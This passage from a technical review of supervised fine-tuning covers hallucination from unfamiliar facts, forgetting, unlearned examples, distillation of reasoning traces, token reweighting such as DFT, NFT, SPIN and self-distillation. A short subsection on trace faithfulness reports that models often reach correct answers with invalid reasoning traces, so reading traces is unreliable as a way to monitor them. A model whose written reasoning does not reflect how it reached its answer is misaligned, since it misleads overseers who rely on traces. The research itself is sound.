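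Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards that same split, whatever the right answer was. When they trained a model on unfamiliar questions with answers spread evenly over the four letters, its probabilities moved towards an even split across all four.

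They then used trivia questions to test whether changing the labels could make a model abstain. When every training question was labeled with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", it increasingly abstained instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions did not vary with familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which examples carry the label, so a developer has to test the model's knowledge to place it.

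This weakens Goldberg's case that RL is necessary. RL also gave poor results in Kang and colleagues' experiments when the reward did not favour abstaining over answering wrongly. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0, the model learned to abstain.

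### Why the model loses facts it knew

A habit of guessing could explain why a model invents answers, but it is less clear why a model would stop giving an answer it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with newer models, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left out the new facts.

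They considered three causes. The model might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To separate these causes, they trained the model on invented places and their countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points when the places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 points when they had random identifiers.

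The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
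| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation k of each name to an output direction u for each answer. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old name by

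$$\delta_y = \eta \, \langle u_y, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two names. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy. The account predicts which names cause more forgetting but not how much they cause.

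The results are strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, since the model learned a million identifiers with little damage to the facts it already knew. They are weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. Identifiers look unlike any real place name, so the model could have learned to guess only when a question contains one. The experiment also tested only facts the model already knew. Interference may corrupt those known answers, and blind guessing may also lead the model to answer questions whose answers it never knew.

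Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the wording of questions matters too. They invented 3,000 people with four attributes, such as a university and a birth year, and taught a model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. During SFT, every question about one attribute concerned people the model didn't know. Its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Including some known people in those questions made the drop considerably smaller, so the overall share of unknown facts does not fully predict the risk.

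In the reasoning tasks of Dang and colleagues, errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on tasks with different wording and the same meaning. They attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name. A penalty that kept attention close to its original state reduced errors, but on real-world questions it did so even though attention to names fell further, so weaker attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

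### Protecting known facts

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, adds facts the model already knows at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. The benefit extended to attributes that the added facts didn't cover. A developer who wants to keep the new facts should still check that the last stage hasn't weakened the model's recall of them.

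Kaplan and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the loss of accuracy on known facts. Updating only the attention layers, which suits developers who don't need the new facts, kept that accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Developers who need the new facts can use self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of itself. It limited the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT.

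Both remedies also helped when Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, a more ordinary setting. Final accuracy on known facts was below the highest value reached in any run by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval, and attention-only training scored about 3 points lower.

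### Examples that stay unlearned

Some examples remain unlearned even after the training loss has levelled off. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned training examples into multiple-choice questions, with the original response as the correct option. They counted an example as unlearned if the tuned model never chose that option in five tries. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

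The test is indirect, because a model may be able to write a response and still fail to pick it from a list. The test can also miss examples the model has not learned, because a model that guesses at random among four options fails all five tries only about 24% of the time.

Xue and colleagues identify five causes and tried a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
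| The base model lacks background knowledge | Continued pretraining on relevant documents, then SFT again | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| The response contradicts what the base model learned | Continued pretraining on verified sources | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Training examples contradict one another | Remove wrong examples and put other conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later data overwrite earlier data | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from subsets that get worse | 1.2 to 1.5 |
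| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Add epochs until validation performance stops improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The gains come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the causes. They also measure overall accuracy rather than how many unlearned examples each remedy fixed. The most useful result is that extra SFT epochs did little when background knowledge was missing. Gekhman and colleagues trained their model until it learned every unknown fact, but it lost known facts. It can therefore be better to leave an unfamiliar example unlearned than to train until the model reproduces it.

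### One question, three treatments

Suppose a training set includes the question "Where is Benedict located?" The base model's answers include Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. A developer can train on the correct answer, drop the example, or replace the answer with "I don't know".

Training on "Hubbard County" may eventually teach the model that fact, but it risks damaging the model's knowledge of other facts. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but the model probably won't have learned the fact by then. Early stopping is also harder when a training mixture contains many tasks that peak at different times.

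Dropping the example protects known facts without reducing accuracy. But finding such examples requires testing, which took more than 15 million model runs for Gekhman and colleagues' dataset. Dropping the example also doesn't train the model to abstain, so it will probably still guess when someone asks about Benedict.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the "I don't know" label on their training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The table shows their results, converted to percentages of all test questions.

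| Response to unknown training questions | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | At the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | After 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | At the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the peak, the new labels removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. The right answers were lost to needless abstention, where a model says it doesn't know something it could have answered. This is a good tradeoff for medical questions but perhaps not for trivia.

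"I don't know" labels also depend on the model. Goldberg warned that a student model trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on facts that it knows but its teacher doesn't. Labels can also go out of date during training. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2 7B only on maybe-known facts and then tested its knowledge again. About 31% of the weakly known facts and 3% of the unknown ones had moved up to maybe known or highly known, though some of these changes were due to chance. Labelling all the weakly known and unknown facts "I don't know" beforehand would have trained the model to withhold some answers that it could have given after training.

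### When SFT can add facts reliably

SFT can add facts, as the million invented places show, but a model may be unable to use a new fact when a question has a different form from the training text. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both copies completed that sentence almost perfectly. When given the list entry "- Capital of X:", one copy never produced the right answer, while the other did so 97.7% of the time.

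One copy succeeded because its earlier training had presented other capitals in five forms, including questions and short dialogues, while the other copy had seen them only as statements. Training the failed copy four times as much on the new facts didn't help. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals raised accuracy on the list form to 90%, so the model had learned a way of retrieving facts that carried over to a different subject. But accuracy on "X's capital is" reached only 16.5%, even after training on the five forms.

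SFT is therefore most reliable for adding facts when the base model already has the background knowledge and the training data include varied ways of asking. Developers also need to protect existing facts, for instance with self-distillation, and test both old and new facts with unfamiliar wording. If the background knowledge is missing, continued pretraining should come first. Jang and colleagues used invented facts and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may need less help with new forms of questions.

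## Training on reasoning traces

Some reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer, are short worked solutions like those in a textbook. Others are long and include checks, backtracking and changes of approach. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. A short worked solution might be:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The 8 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

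An excerpt from a long trace might be:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. Wait, 12 is divisible by both, so I've counted it twice. Is the overlap the multiples of 4 × 6 = 24? No, 12 isn't a multiple of 24. The overlap must be the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of those. That gives 41 − 8 = 33. Let me test the method on 1 to 12. The numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 12, and 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. That matches, so the answer is 33.

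The SFT loss normally covers the whole trace, so the student learns to write the mistaken steps as well as the corrections. People usually leave mistaken steps out of the solutions they publish, so developers get most long traces from models that learned to write them through RL.

### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used SFT alone to train six smaller open models on 800,000 examples they had generated with DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with RL for over 10,000 steps. The table shows percentages of problems solved. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

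| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
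| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did far worse on science questions and programming. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model beat the RL-only model on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME.

This is a strong result for distillation when a good teacher already exists. It doesn't show that SFT can replace RL, because the teacher's solutions came from a 671-billion-parameter model trained with RL. Guo and colleagues also expected RL to improve the distilled students further.

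### A thousand examples or hundreds of thousands

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used a Gemini model to write a reasoning trace for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

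*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 examples. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% and 59.2% with about a hundred times as much data. But the comparison dataset, NuminaMath, also differs in having short solutions. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on NuminaMath's short solutions lowered its MATH score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces raised it to 89.2%. Ye and colleagues also selected their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, to discard the easier ones.

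*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) instead reported gains from training on far more data, and OLMo 3's developers later used an extended version of its dataset. Results that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled for Qwen models of the same size suggest how a thousand examples can be enough for one purpose and too few for another.

| Model with 32 billion parameters | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
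| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

A thousand examples gave 83% of the largest gain on MATH but only about half of the largest gain on AIME. That is enough data for a developer who would be happy with 92% on MATH, but not for one who wants 70% on AIME. The models had different teachers, so the amount of data may not explain all of the difference. But Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the only teacher and also found that scores kept rising as they increased the data from 4,000 to 64,000 traces.

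*s1* offers only weak evidence that more data adds little. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the 1,000 selected examples. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better with the full set.

The base model also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had already gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning only activated it. Ye and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a few examples are enough if the model has the necessary knowledge and the examples show it how to use that knowledge at length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and an older model, Qwen1.5 32B Chat, on the same examples, and the older model scored far lower on AIME and MATH. This supports their hypothesis, although the two models may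 differ in more than their pretraining.

Li and colleagues provide further, indirect support. They let untuned models attempt each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Fine-tuning on 17,000 long traces gave about the same score as allowing the untuned model 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning. Small datasets therefore seem to work best on models that can already reach the right answer occasionally. A weaker model can still improve with much more data, as the Llama 8B student did when it reached 50.4% on AIME after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

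### What in a trace teaches

Li and colleagues corrupted the content of traces and the order of their steps in separate experiments. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on each corrupted version. When they changed the order or selection of steps, they left the final write-up of the solution intact.

| Training traces | Average on four mathematics tests |
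| --- | --- |
| None (untuned model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

They conclude that a trace's structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The collapse to 2.7 is hard to reconcile with that. A simple calculation suggests why the student could still learn with 70% of digits randomized but not with 100%. At 70%, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time, because 30% of digits are untouched and a tenth of the random ones match by chance. Each of the other nine digits appears about 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the best prediction. When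 every digit is randomized, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't learn arithmetic from the traces.

Structure and content are also hard to separate. A step about triangles in the middle of a counting problem is wrong content as well as bad structure, and deleting steps also shortens the trace. The safer conclusion is that student models learn from steps that follow from earlier ones and can average out a good deal of random error.

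In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on reasoning traces written by people, or on traces from Gemma 2 27B that led to either correct or wrong final answers. On grade-school problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% with the larger model's correct solutions and 40% with its wrong ones. On MATH, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%. The two-point lead of wrong solutions over human ones on MATH is about ten problems out of 500, and the paper reports each model's best test score during training, so that lead alone would mean little.

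In a second experiment, the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details. Training on the paraphrases raised the MATH score from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model. These paraphrases were meant to be correct, but reports sometimes merge the two experiments into a claim that paraphrases containing errors beat human solutions.

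Chandra and colleagues argue that a student learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself. Consistent with this, the student's initial loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct ones. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable, lowering perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases may also have been clearer.

A trace's final answer is a poor guide to the quality of its steps. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of the ten wrong-answer traces they inspected from Gemma 2 27B, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted the same selections repeatedly and missed others, but its total of 3 + 3 + 3 happened to be right.

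These results are a reason to keep some traces that a final-answer check would discard. Muennighoff and colleagues did so deliberately, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 examples correct. But correctness still matters, especially among traces from the same source. On Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, and training on these gave a score of 8%, below the untuned model's 12%.

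### Trace length and student size

In a study by Wu and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites this study and also describes a common view that longer traces teach more.

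An invented example shows how such an inverted U can arise. Suppose a model can solve a problem in one large step, four medium steps or twelve small ones, and gets each step right with probability 0.68, 0.95 or 0.97 respectively. Its chances of getting every step right are then 68%, 81% and 69%. Splitting the problem makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A better model could take larger steps, so it would need fewer.

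A long response can also be a sign that the problem is hard. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on AIME, they resampled until every response fit under a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that short responses were often on the right track from the start, whereas long ones contained attempts to correct mistakes. So even if long responses are often wrong, shortening them won't necessarily help.

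Several studies in the survey found that long traces from strong teachers can be hard for small students to learn from. Researchers got better results by mixing in short solutions, using a smaller teacher, or training a medium-sized model first and having it write the traces for the small one. A stronger teacher may even give worse results if its traces explore many branches instead of working steadily towards an answer.

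DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on AIME for its size, but Guo and colleagues did not also train it on shorter or simpler traces, so the result doesn't show whether it would have learned more from them. Their RL experiments suggest one reason small models struggle. As responses grew longer, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters tended to repeat themselves, and the extra length did not make them more accurate.

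### Reasoning or copying the form

A student can learn to write text that resembles reasoning without solving more problems. Similarly, students in the earlier imitation study copied ChatGPT's use of lists but did not match its accuracy. After training on shuffled traces, Li and colleagues' student began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It also referred to cases it had never introduced. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untuned model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell from 56.7 to 53.5.

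The student trained on correct traces without the keywords scored 63.0. The typical phrases are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a student uses its trace by changing the trace while the student is writing it. Muennighoff and colleagues changed traces with a method called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and adds "Wait". In one example, their model, s1, counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to end its reasoning. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the word and counted three.

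Accuracy generally rose as the program allowed longer reasoning. Extending traces raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems, before the gains stopped. Blocking the end marker too often could send the model into a loop. The gain from extension is small, but the overall pattern is evidence that the model's answers depend on the text it has written.

It is harder to settle whether SFT taught the reasoning or only a format that lets the model use skills it already had. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model learned the format. They also cite studies in which fine-tuned models solved problems that the base models had missed in many attempts, or combined simple skills to solve more complex problems. These findings are compatible if a few examples teach the format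 and many examples also improve the skills.

### Whether the trace explains the answer

A reasoning trace can help a model and still be a poor account of how it reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems whose traces can be fully verified, using a model trained only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace, rising to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training on valid traces still substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in the training data.

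The mismatch was larger in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which tested student models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on question answering. It reports correct answers with incorrect traces in 25.7% to 71.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Training on correct traces gave the highest answer accuracy on only one of three datasets. Training on incorrect traces gave the highest accuracy on another, and ordinary SFT did on the third.

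Filtering training data by final answer can encourage this mismatch. The course-selection trace would pass such a filter, and a student trained on it would learn to write an invalid count followed by the right total.

Neither study directly measures what determined the answer. An invalid trace may contain a mistake that the answer doesn't depend on, and a valid one may accompany an answer that the model would have given anyway. A better test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In the experiments on role labels, Qwen2.5 72B usually adopted a false statement inserted into its reasoning, but models sometimes recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. The written steps can strongly influence the answer, but a reader can't assume that the answer follows from them. Monitoring a model by reading its traces is probably riskiest on problems harder than those in its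 training data, where *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found the most invalid traces with correct answers.

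## Learning signals beyond imitating good answers

Plain SFT provides no signal about which answers are bad, weights every response token equally, and trains on text that the model might never have written. Researchers have extended SFT to address each of these limitations.

Token weighting keeps the demonstrations and changes only how much each token counts in the loss, so it is still SFT. Methods that use negative examples need bad answers as well as good ones. Most also use a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers, which makes them similar to preference training or RL. In on-policy learning from demonstrations, the model writes its own responses and the demonstrations guide the corrections. This approach doesn't use the SFT loss, but it still needs no reward.

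### Weighting tokens by their probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive a token weight by comparing SFT with RL. The RL update follows the policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability by its reward r:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

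SFT instead raises the log-probability of a fixed response y*. To put this in the same form, imagine that the model samples responses and earns a reward of 1 only for an exact copy of y*. It would rarely produce that copy, so each success has to count 1/P times for the average to come out right:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

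The SFT gradient is therefore a policy gradient with an all-or-nothing reward and an implicit weight of one over the response's probability. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalization. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the probability to cancel it. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, so they do this token by token:

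$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

Here pₜ is the probability of response token t, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the weight as a constant. Since p times the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p, DFT maximizes the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the SFT loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by only 0.01, but DFT counts both increases equally.

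However, training changes these probabilities only by changing the model's score for each token. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the demonstrated token.

| Probability of the token | Implicit weight, 1/p | Push under SFT, 1 − p | Push under DFT, p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes the token with probability 0.01 about ten times as hard as the one with probability 0.9, while DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard. The table also weakens the argument about instability, because the push under SFT never exceeds 1. The factor of 1/p only makes up for how rarely the model would sample the demonstration, and SFT doesn't sample from the model.

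The reported gains are nevertheless large. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 NuminaMath problems and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

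On the programming benchmark HumanEval, SFT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7. But SFT on NuminaMath is a weak baseline, since the dataset's short solutions had made a stronger Qwen model worse at mathematics in an earlier study. Wu and colleagues also tested with random sampling, which favours a model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens. They found that DFT pushed more tokens to very high or very low probabilities, so part of the gain may come from more consistent answers. In a case study in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), DFT raised the model's confidence across the whole response much as SFT did, which leaves less variety for later RL to explore.

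The main objection to DFT is that a token can be improbable because it carries new information. If a base model has never learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County, it assigns "Hubbard" a low probability, and DFT gives that token almost no weight. Wu and colleagues confirmed this weakness on Natural Questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend plain SFT for teaching facts. But on mathematics data, the tokens that DFT left least likely were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "let" and commas.

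Yu and colleagues point out in their survey that probability alone can't separate these cases. Some later methods therefore add entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.01, the model may spread the rest over dozens of reasonable words, which gives high entropy, or assign 0.97 to one other word, which gives low entropy. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes a method called EAFT, which weakens the update in the low-entropy case. RankTuner, which Yu and colleagues describe, strengthens it. Entropy can't be used to decide which method is right, because it doesn't show whether the model or the demonstration is mistaken.

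### Lowering the probability of bad answers

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used negative examples to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss adds a penalty for each token c in a set C of unwanted candidates:

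$$L_t = -\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\left(1 - P_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token adds 2.30α to the loss if its probability is 0.9, but only 0.11α if its probability is 0.1. The unwanted tokens were those already in the text, apart from the correct next token. In another version, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalized tokens in repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced repetition.

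Unlikelihood training works well when a program can identify the bad tokens. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is harder to use, because most of its tokens may be correct and checking the final answer doesn't show where the mistake is.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use whole wrong answers instead. In Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), the model answers each question several times and a program checks the results. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, runs SFT on the right answers and throws the others away. NFT keeps both. If the model is right with probability q, its distribution over answers is a mixture of its right answers (P⁺) and its wrong ones (P⁻):

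$$P_{\text{old}} = q P^{+} + (1 - q) P^{-}$$

The goal is to train a new model Pθ to match P⁺. Putting Pθ in place of P⁺ and rearranging gives the distribution of wrong answers that it implies:

$$P_\theta^{-} = \frac{P_{\text{old}} - q P_\theta}{1 - q}$$

NFT runs ordinary SFT on the right answers with Pθ and on the wrong answers with this implied distribution. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and gives one wrong answer another 40% of the time. At the start, Pθ equals P_old, so the implied probability of that wrong answer is (0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4)/0.6 = 0.4. If the answer's probability under Pθ falls to 0, its implied probability rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Maximizing the probability of wrong answers under the implied distribution therefore makes them less likely under the model.

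Chen and colleagues report that NFT clearly beat rejection fine-tuning on mathematics with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It also matched or beat GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. They prove that, with a suitable weight for each question, NFT and GRPO make identical updates when the model trains only once on each fresh batch of answers. For example, if two of eight answers are right, both methods give each right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. NFT is better understood as RL written in the notation of supervised learning, because it has no demonstrations and depends on a checker to mark answers right or wrong.

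### Learning from flawed answers without a checker

In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), the prompt contains a question and an unreliable answer, and the model learns to write a critique of that answer. For the earlier problem about numbers divisible by 4 or 6, the flawed answer might be 41, and the critique would explain that 41 counts the multiples of 12 twice.

The model trains on the critique with the ordinary SFT loss and never trains to write the flawed answer. The paper reports accuracy 4% to 10% higher than with SFT on six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so the method is also distillation, and the model can learn from GPT-4o's explanations as well as from the contrast with a mistake.

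SPIN, the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), needs only the original demonstrations. A model that has already gone through SFT answers the training prompts, and SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's answer as the rejected one. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the demonstration relative to that of the rejected answer, with both measured against the previous version of the model. The new model then generates the rejected answers for the next round. If its answers became indistinguishable from the demonstrations, there would be no contrast left to learn from.

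The paper tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a large chat dataset. One round gave results comparable to DPO trained on 62,000 new preference examples, and the next round beat DPO on most of the test datasets. SPIN is preference training with automatically generated pairs. It assumes the demonstration is always better than the model's own answer, an assumption that becomes less safe as the model improves. If a weak writer supplied a demonstration worse than the model's answer, SPIN would train the model away from the better answer.

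### A model that teaches itself from a demonstration

SFT, Critique Fine-Tuning and the demonstration half of SPIN all train on text from someone else. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use demonstrations without making the model copy them. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), relies on the fact that a model usually performs better with a worked example in its prompt. For each demonstration, training follows four steps:

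1. The student receives only the user's request and writes a response.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the request and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It computes the probabilities it would give to every possible token at each position in the student's response.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the teacher's weights then follow the student's slowly.

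With c as the demonstration, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, c)\right)$$

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by reversing the order of the two distributions at each token, while still training on text the student wrote.

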